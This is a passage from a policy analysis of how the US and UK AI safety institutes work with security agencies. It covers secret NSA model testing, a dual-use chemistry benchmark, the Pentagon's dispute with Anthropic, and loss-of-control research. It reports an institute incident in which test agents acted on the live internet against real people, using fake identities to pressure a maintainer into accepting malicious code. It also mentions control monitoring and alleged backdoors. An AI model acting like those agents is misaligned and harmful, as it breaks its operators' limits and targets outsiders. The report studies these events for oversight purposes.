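Little else about the process became public in its first months. In early August the White House announced that it had finalised the tests, but it gave no details of the metrics, how agencies would report the results, or whether they would publish any (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing*). Later that month, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA had a key role in the programme, but that its deputy director had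 not identified the participating companies. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) grants that publishing it would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect, but she objects to the lack of any other check. Trump did not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She also suspects that developers' employees without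 clearance may never learn how their own model scored. If so, the engineers best placed to fix a weakness might not know that the benchmark had revealed it.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, focuses on who judges the models. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise is outside the process to catch errors. Liu proposes handing the technical assessment to federally funded research centres such as MITRE or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, while cleared agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, and using them would be a real improvement on a single agency checking its own work. However, Liu would have the Defense Department choose them, and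 several already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be much less independent of the security establishment than of the companies.

The NSA's channel overlaps with the center's work. According to the Wall Street Journal report, some administration officials complained that the order had given a new group a job the center was already doing. OpenAI asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's specialists the central role in any cybersecurity testing. If the NSA keeps the lead, a cyber researcher at the civilian center may end up advising on a benchmark while a military intelligence agency sets its threshold.

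### DualChem, an unclassified test

Some joint work is easier for outsiders to examine. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center. The partnership began in February 2025 and is a cooperative research agreement, a standard legal form for joint research between a US agency and a company. Scale asked which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, a company executive told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

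DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts compiled them and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks consisted mostly of openly harmful requests, which a well-trained model refuses. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. For example, a drug company or a poisoner might use a procedure for synthesising a protein.

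Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the test. They typically answered half of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also differed markedly from those of experts. Even when a model identified a possible dangerous use, it usually answered anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship. This may worry governments more than the models' chemistry scores, which will rise with each new generation, because developers could try to correct the failure to refuse now.

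The scores do not measure how much closer a model would bring a novice to a weapon. Evaluators call this uplift, meaning the help a model adds to what a person could already do. If 20 novices in 100 can complete a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 35 in 100 can do it when they also have a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Measuring uplift directly requires people to attempt the tasks, but evaluators cannot let participants finish making a chemical weapon. Written questions are cheaper and safer, but they do not test whether someone could carry out the answer in a laboratory. To address this difficulty, the center released a draft guide in November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with "SI" standing for super intelligence, and invited comments until 22 February.

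DualChem is less open than it looks because Scale withholds the test data. It does so to stop developers from training their models on the answers, which would make the scores mean little, and not because of classification. A university chemist can read what the benchmark measures and how the models performed, but has to trust Scale for the rest. Scale also has an interest in the result. Its executive told FedScoop that the company could build such tests for any subject the government cares about, and it would like DualChem to serve as a blueprint. The government remains responsible for analysing the results and making policy from them.

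### The British partnerships

The British institute's closest documented tie to defence is its work with Dstl on dual-use science, which Kyle mentioned in his letter to Onwurah. Dstl is an obvious partner because its scientists at Porton Down study defences against chemical and biological weapons. They can judge whether a model's instructions for making a toxic agent would work, and the institute's own staff can find the prompts that get the model to produce them.

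Kyle's letter gives less detail about the process than CAISI's announcement. He used the verb "collaborate" without explaining whether Dstl's scientists question the models themselves or only mark answers that the institute sends them. He also did not identify who reads the joint findings. Dstl is part of the Ministry of Defence, so its staff could easily pass the results of their own work to military colleagues, though they may not do so.

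The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and advises the public and businesses on defending their systems. Kyle called it the national technical authority for cyber security, including the security of AI, and said that the institute built on its expertise. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), by October 2026 the two bodies were working together on how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies that governments usually plan for. The resulting plan would be for the government's own use, so here the NCSC uses the institute's knowledge as well as providing expertise.

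Kyle also named the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) as a partner, separately from the "national security community", but did not explain who funds it or which defence bodies belong to it. It is therefore unclear from the letter alone whether an institute researcher on a LASR project would be working with the armed forces. That depends on who funds the project and who receives the results, and a researcher should ask about both before joining.

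American and British evaluators also work with each other. The Cabinet Office said that the institute's tests of the latest models in October 2026 followed work with leading developers and the US government. A second government's specialists could catch mistakes that a single team would miss. But this check is limited because the two countries' security agencies are close allies and may share the same assumptions.

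### Threats from commercial models and tools for the armed forces

The joint work described so far mostly tests what a malicious user could do with a commercial model. A defence ministry that wants to buy an AI system needs different information, because a model could pass a threat evaluation and fail a test of the ministry's own task, or vice versa. For a model that summarises text, a threat evaluator removes the safeguards, assumes a capable enemy and treats a high score as a sign of danger. A buyer for an intelligence unit tests the version that analysts will use, on the kind of messages they read, and checks what it leaves out or makes up.

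NIST described TRAINS in 2024 as a way to stop adversaries from misusing American technology, which makes it a threat-testing body. As Kyle describes it, the British work with Dstl is also threat testing. The institutes' parent agencies do some work on tools for government, but the clear cases are not weapons. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a consortium group that works with IARPA on language models for analysts. The center also works on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government. In Britain, two pilots used frontier AI to find and help fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems.

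The two kinds of testing overlap most in cyber operations. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is a threat if a criminal uses it, and a valuable tool for defending or attacking a network. Trump's order treats such models as both. The NSA, which defends American systems and spies on foreign ones, decides which models are capable enough to need special handling. The Department of Homeland Security is supposed to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and others get access to these models where appropriate.

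TRAINS has a similar ambiguity. Its subjects include "conventional military capabilities", and one of its founding members is the Pentagon office that promotes the use of AI in the armed forces. An evaluation showing that a model plans military logistics well could serve as a warning that an enemy might use the model, or as a reason for the Pentagon to buy it. A researcher may agree to measure this ability only to provide the warning, but the Pentagon office will learn about it from the same report.

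## Does the institutes' testing change how armed forces use AI?

A defence official may read an institute's evaluation and still buy, approve and use AI exactly as before. In some cases, a public document shows that an institute's work affected a military decision (documented influence). In others, a public document gives the full official basis for a decision, and that basis includes no institute's work (documented absence). Often no public record settles the matter, and the institute could have had great influence in secret or none at all.

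The most detailed American evidence comes from a lawsuit. In 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, which had agreed to let the US center test its models, and Anthropic sued. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled on 27 August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives her reasons and describes how the Pentagon approves and tests an AI model.

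### How a model reaches the Pentagon's networks

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. Several bodies approved the company or its products during this period.

| Approval | Who gave it | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret facility clearance | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, after 18 months of vetting | Whether the company could support classified projects |
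| Cloud authorisation, June 2025 | General Services Administration and the Pentagon | Security of unclassified and controlled unclassified data |
| Contract worth up to $200 million over two years, July 2025 | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | Bringing AI into use across the department |
| Release of each new Claude model for operations | The Pentagon, after tests by its own staff and cloud providers | Security, and how the model behaves |

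An institute's results would be most useful when a new model is released and someone examines its behaviour. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Lin took this description from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Ramasamy had an interest in making the tests sound thorough, but the government did not rebut his description and relied on it in its own arguments.

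The center has no part in the process Ramasamy described. Its results may still have reached the Pentagon's evaluators, since a company may not know what agencies tell one another. The most likely channel is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which joined the TRAINS taskforce at its founding and later awarded Anthropic's contract. Its officials could have used the center's results when choosing what to buy, but the available descriptions do not show whether they did. When CAISI listed the benefits of its testing agreements in May 2026, it did not mention military purchasing. A clause in a defence authorization act or in the Pentagon's procurement terms that required the center's findings would be much stronger evidence of influence. Lin's ruling did not depend on such a clause.

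The center might also affect the armed forces indirectly, by persuading companies to improve their models. But some improvements may not reach the military version. Commercial Claude is protected by training that makes it follow human intentions more reliably, software that detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot intervene. If an evaluator found a flaw in the commercial monitoring and Anthropic fixed it, soldiers using Claude Gov might not benefit. Improvements to training are more likely to carry over.

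### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general rule, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

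Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave reasons that were partly technical. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and might, in surveillance, collect more information about Americans than its user intended. An institute could test both claims because they concern how a model behaves. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms.

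The two sides disagreed about who may decide that a model is not ready for a task. A civilian institute, which was neither selling the model nor buying it, could have offered a judgement, but in Lin's account of the negotiations neither side asked for one.

On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and won only one of the cases.

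| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Must the government fear deliberate sabotage? | Yes | No |
| Main reason | Officials had punished Anthropic for public criticism and had no real basis for fearing sabotage | Officials could reasonably fear that Claude would prove unreliable during operations |

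The Pentagon's reasons changed as the dispute went on. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, first argued in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Ramasamy gave evidence that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and argued instead that it might poison a later version. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

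The appeals court judges ruled differently largely because they were interpreting a different law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but thought that under FASCSA it was enough that Claude could be a risk. They relied partly on an agency's complaint that Claude had refused to answer its researchers' questions. This apparently happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff, as Lin noted, were using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the judges also gave weight to its theoretical ability to push updates.

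On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

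The Pentagon moved its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers while the cases continued. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that 90% of the work had moved, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a day later that the rest would soon follow. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

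Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted article on Freedom Bunker. He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the undisputed facts in Lin's ruling, according to which Anthropic was insisting on only two restrictions by early 2026.

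### Did the center's results play a part?

The center's testing appears to have played no part in the designation that Lin struck down. She wrote that Michael's memo contained the government's entire rationale, and she described no evaluation by the center among the documents behind the decision. The file also held a contractor's due diligence report, which she found gave no evidence of the supposed risks. She noted that the file did not discuss the Pentagon's own ability to test Claude before using it.

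The rules did not require the center's opinion either. Under Section 3252 the defense secretary consults officials of his own department, and the Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, although he was the official negotiating with Anthropic. Two other officials then recommended the designation to Hegseth, who signed it.

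The official reasons for the decision that Anthropic challenged in court do not mention the center's testing, though this is only one decision. Someone may have telephoned the center without recording the call. But the government probably did not keep a helpful test result secret, because it had good reason to produce one once Anthropic sued, and it filed the whole administrative record publicly. The evidence that the two law firms describe in the FASCSA case is also about past refusals, contract terms and Anthropic's ability to change its models.

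It is harder to tell whether CAISI influenced the Pentagon's choice of other suppliers. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI four days later. Anthropic had made its agreement with CAISI well before either company, and the Pentagon still shut it out. A testing agreement was therefore not enough to keep a company on military networks, and the dates suggest that the Pentagon did not require a publicly announced one before admitting a company. CAISI may have tested Google's or xAI's models earlier, since it called the new agreements "expanded" collaborations. These accounts do not show whether Pentagon officials saw any results before choosing suppliers.

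The center's relationship with Anthropic seems to have survived the dispute. Trump's instruction to stop using the company's technology also applied to the Commerce Department, and some of the department's offices removed Anthropic's products in early March. Lin suspended the instruction on 26 March. In May CAISI described its earlier partnerships as renegotiated, so it was apparently still cooperating with a company that another part of the government had called a danger to national security.

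Not all of the Pentagon's agencies shunned Anthropic. The NSA, a member of TRAINS, began using the company's Mythos model in the spring, according to news reports that Lin cites. Michael said in May that Mythos was a separate matter because it could find and patch weaknesses in software. The center specialises in measuring such abilities, so its results were more likely to matter here than in an argument over contract terms, though Lin does not say whether they did.

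The center's usual tests would not have answered the appeals court's main worry, that Claude might refuse an order during an operation and cause deaths. Testing a model with its safeguards weakened or removed shows little about how often the version soldiers use will refuse a lawful request. To address that worry, the center would have had to test Claude Gov itself on military tasks.

In a brief supporting a rehearing, seventeen former national-security officials argued that companies would hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). If the officials are right, an evaluator at the center who persuades a company to strengthen its safeguards could be making that company's model harder to sell to the Pentagon. Still, the appeals court's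 fear of refusals in combat has some basis, because a model can get people killed by wrongly refusing an order, as well as by wrongly obeying one.

In the American debate, Harris and Cho's paper on considerations for Congress cites the British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 when discussing the limits of frontier models. Whether such models are reliable enough for military use was a central question between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The institute's influence here is documented but slight, since its report informed a paper about a military decision and not the decision itself. That influence was possible only because the institute had published its findings.

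### The Arondite contract

The British government has been buying AI for its armed forces too. On 2 December 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a British defence technology company. It was one of the first two awards from a £180 million programme that makes the government an early customer for British AI firms. Under the contract Arondite will extend Cobalt, software that the Royal Navy and the army's 16 Air Assault Brigade already use, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

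The Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* describes a separate deal, announced on 12 November, to deploy Cobalt across the UK Commando Force. The software connects the commandos' sensors, autonomous platforms and data feeds in one system and is meant to help them decide faster. If an AI model inside such a system misreads a sensor report or leaves out a warning, a commander may act on the mistake within minutes.

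The December contract will also make testing harder. Arondite is to let the Ministry of Defence swap AI models from many suppliers in and out of Cobalt without replacing the underlying systems. This reduces the ministry's dependence on any one company, which is attractive after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. But each swap may create a combination that nobody has tested. Suppose evaluators find that one model summarises drone reports accurately, and the ministry then replaces it with a cheaper one that drops details when reports conflict. The earlier result no longer applies, although the software may look the same to the commander using it.

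The AI Security Institute could help with part of this, since it may already know the weaknesses of several candidates for Cobalt from its pre-release tests. Someone would have to test separately how a model behaves when connected to a commando unit's sensors. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* explains that the work is led by Taskforce RAID, the ministry's effort to move AI tools quickly from development into operations. The taskforce may welcome ready-made results, or may regard another round of checks as a delay.

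The Cabinet Office's announcement gives the institute no role. It mentions tests in "real-world settings" but does not name an independent tester or anyone who will approve the system for use. Narayan said that ethical and responsible use of AI tools would be critical, but did not explain how anyone would check it. The institute's absence is noticeable because the Cabinet Office now houses it, and Narayan had himself talked about its tests of new models in October.

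Even so, the announcement is not evidence that the institute is uninvolved, because the government wrote it to promote two contracts and would not normally list approval steps in such a text. The institute's scientists may be advising the ministry through Dstl, with which they already work on dual-use science, or they may not know about Cobalt at all. The contract, the ministry's rules for approving AI, or a minister's answer to an MP would be better evidence of whether the institute is involved. An MP could ask whether the institute will test the models that Arondite connects to Cobalt, who in the ministry will read the results, and whether that person can stop a model from going into service.

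## What has the security mandate done to work on loss of control?

In Britain, work on loss of control grew after ministers renamed the institute. Three of its teams study the subject, and by February 2026 it had raised £27 million for outside research on it. In the United States, Howard Lutnick left the subject out of the center's tasks in June 2025. The center returned to it in October 2026, when it joined two security agencies in advising developers on AI agents that break the limits set by their operators.

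In early 2025, it was unclear whether the new security mandates would help or hurt work on loss of control. Security agencies are more familiar with misuse, so a researcher could reasonably have expected the mandates to push loss of control aside. But ministers may also fund a subject more readily once they regard it as a matter of national security.

### The British teams

The press announcement of the British institute's new name did not mention loss of control. But in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. This took up one sentence, after he had mentioned weapons and cyberattacks.

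The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, covers six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, society's resilience to widespread AI, and AI's influence on people. Three teams work on loss of control. The Autonomous Systems team measures whether models could defeat the controls on them and how inclined they are to try. The Control team assumes that a model may misbehave and designs ways to limit the damage, such as monitoring by other AI models. The Alignment team looks for ways to build models that do not attempt harm. It has started with honesty, because a system that deceives its developers can hide other things they need to know.

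Part of this research is writing safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The Control team sketched one for a hypothetical AI agent with access to sensitive information inside an AI company. The company would have to establish that its testers had found out how well the agent could leak the information if it tried, that the safeguards would work as well in daily use as in the tests, and that its estimate of the remaining risk was conservative. If daily use differs from the tests, the argument fails even if the testers did their work properly.

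The Control team focuses on AI systems used inside the companies that build them, where the systems may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. Its researchers would not study drones or command systems. The institute shares its research with national-security partners, so the findings could still reach the armed forces, but defence officials would have to work out how to apply them to military systems.

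Secrecy affects the institute's other work more than its loss-of-control research. The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive, and its agenda leaves out the details of dual-use science, where it works with Dstl. But it describes its loss-of-control research at length, and it has released ControlArena, a set of simulated company systems for testing safeguards, for anyone to use. A researcher who wants to publish is probably better off on the Control or Alignment team than in dual-use science.

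The agenda does not give team sizes, so it cannot show whether loss of control gained or lost staff relative to cyber misuse. The AI Security Institute was still publishing on the subject in May 2026, when it released a piece under the heading "Model Transparency" on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

### The Alignment Project

The institute's grants are a better guide to its priorities, because each programme has a stated subject and size. The first two programmes had little to do with loss of control.

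| Programme | Announced or opened | Subject | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | How finance, health care, energy and other systems cope with AI failures | 20 projects |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | Open questions in AI safety and security, with cyberattacks and misuse as examples | £50,000 to £200,000 per project |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Alignment and control | £50,000 to £1 million per project, more than 60 projects |

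According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the institute was renamed. The Alignment Project opened less than five months later and offered grants up to five times as large, although the Challenge Fund had suggested that misuse would dominate the new mandate.

The project began with over £15 million. Further funders joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

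The British institute pays only part of this. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* names these other funders:

- the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research
- two British public research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency
- four technology companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic
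- charities, funds and investors, including Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

No defence ministry or intelligence agency is among the funders, so a researcher can work on loss of control here without military money. Some of the money does come from companies whose products the research is supposed to make safer. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* justifies the gift by arguing that no single organisation can make highly capable AI safe, and that the field needs ideas from outside the leading companies. But each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a company could prefer research that suits its own methods.

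In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute asks how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten "our collective security" even if they attempt to, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Apart from the reference to security, a university department could have written the same questions. The funded projects come from mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language that people can read. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying, among other things, how choosing what an AI system remembers or forgets might shape its behaviour.

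Independent teams and researchers at any university, start-up or nonprofit in the world could apply, subject to due diligence. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans over several weeks before expert reviewers made a final assessment. About one in thirteen applicants received a grant. The grant covers all eligible costs and goes to the researcher's host organisation, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*.

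Successful applicants have less freedom over the terms. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, they had a week to review and sign a standard funding agreement that the institute does not negotiate. The institute pays monthly in arrears if grantees report on their milestones, and it reviews a final report on each project. Applicants must explain how they will share their findings, so the institute evidently expects them to publish. But other funders may use their own agreements, so two grantees in the same round could have different rights over their results. A researcher who cares about publication should read the relevant agreement before spending weeks on a proposal.

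The programme's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the institute promised that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August it had closed applications and said it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It did not explain the change. One well-funded round is good evidence that the security mandate did not crowd out work on loss of control in 2025, but it does not show a lasting government commitment.

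### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

In December 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described early signs of autonomy-related abilities, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and none of the models the institute tested showed harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, such behaviour occurred in one of its cyber tests.

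The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an evaluation in which AI agents were given a hacking challenge on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. Evaluators ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, the agents went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions.

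| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The agent also contacted people directly and left material in public that later agents found and used. The institute found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on someone's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

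Unsanctioned actions occurred in about a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs, but this figure is not the probability that the model will misbehave. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and some runs left behind material that influenced others. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the public versions may behave differently.

The institute created several of the conditions itself. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and didn't reconsider that choice quickly enough as models improved. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. That explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also broke the limits in some runs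 where they had everything they needed.

Another weakness was that nobody was monitoring the evaluation with a purpose-built tool when the unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on the morning of 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. Later that day the institute disabled access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

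The evaluators were testing for misuse and wanted to know what a skilled human attacker could do with the model, so they gave the agents the freedom such an attacker would have. This was reasonable as long as the danger came from the person using the model, and the institute applied tighter network controls in all its other evaluations. But the design left the evaluators unprepared for an agent that chose its own targets. At the time, the institute had a Control team that specialised in monitoring and restricting AI agents, but its expertise evidently did not shape the cyber tests enough.

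The incident meets only part of the definition of loss of control. The agents did things their operators had not intended, but people could still stop them, and did so as soon as they noticed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents did not break out of the institute's protected test environment. The institute could not establish when, or whether, the agents had treated the people they contacted as real rather than part of a fictional exercise. That distinction should do little to reassure a company or armed force that wants to use such agents, because an agent that mistakes the real world for an exercise can do just as much damage.

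The institute now requires its staff to justify internet access in each evaluation, and it is adding live monitoring and extra checks that the intended solution works. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The institute concluded that the incident pointed to a shift in risk, because capable agents inside a research organisation can cause harm that nobody intended. Its clearest evidence on loss of control came from its work on cyberattacks, the kind of work the new mandate favoured.

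### The directors' letter to the Prime Minister

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, wrote the letter of 29 November 2026 that Burnham quoted to MPs the next day. Burnham also asked the institute to publish it. The passages of the letter in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* contain a forecast, a claim about recent progress and a judgement of today's safety methods, and the directors did not express the same confidence in each.

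The institute's leaders were least sure of their forecast that AI could outpace human control, and said they "remain highly uncertain" about it. They limited the forecast to "the current course", which allows for a different outcome if governments or companies act. When the UK government founded the institute in 2023, it attributed the worry about losing control to "some experts", but by 2026 the people running the institute held a version of that worry themselves.

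The directors' claim about progress concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. They thought it had "come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty".

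Salvaggio is sceptical because Anthropic commissioned METR's report, was about to sell its shares to the public, and had blacked out the evidence that METR found most useful. His objections reduce the weight of the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it describes people working faster with AI, not AI working without them. The directors' phrase is compatible with this, since a prospect can come closer and still be some way off.

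They were firmest about safety methods, writing that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The institute had taken much the same view in its 2025 agenda, writing that there was no known reliable way to prevent sufficiently capable AI systems from getting past safeguards and causing harm. The urgency was new in November 2026, but the institute had held this view for at least eighteen months, so the security mandate had not stopped it from holding the view or from repeating it to the Prime Minister.

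Someone can accept everything the directors wrote about current safety methods and still expect researchers to improve them in time, because a lack of evidence that the methods will work is not evidence that they will fail. The disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. The directors' wording places it on whoever claims that the methods will be good enough, as regulators usually do with drugs and aircraft. Developers can argue that nobody has evidence about systems that do not exist yet, and that waiting for it would stop progress altogether.

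Burnham took the letter seriously. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an agreement that he called the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four principles he wants other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
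- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, including science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Human control comes first in this list and misuse last, the reverse of Kyle's order in Munich. Burnham also gave the institute the new task of publishing proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and other countries can draw on its expertise.

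Burnham's measures on loss of control were weaker than his language, and the legal duties and much of the practical detail concern hostile hackers. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing by the institute, so cooperation remains voluntary. The legislation he promised in the same announcement deals with cyberattacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for services such as health, energy and water, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government's Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the government did not say how it would divide the sum.

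WSOC-TV reported that, on the day of Burnham's appearance, Anthropic announced it was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The timing alone does not show that the letter or his calls to AI companies influenced the decision.

### The American research programme

In the United States, loss of control returned to the government's agenda through defence research. The White House proposed that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the Pentagon, lead the Action Plan's research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. It reasoned that advanced AI is hard to rely on in defence and other work where lives are at stake, because even experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

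A safety researcher could agree with all of that, and Amodei made a related argument when he refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous warfare. But the White House treated unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI, and a DARPA programme could succeed on those terms by making models dependable enough for weapons. Its control methods might be the same as the British institute's, but its sponsor would want them for a different reason.

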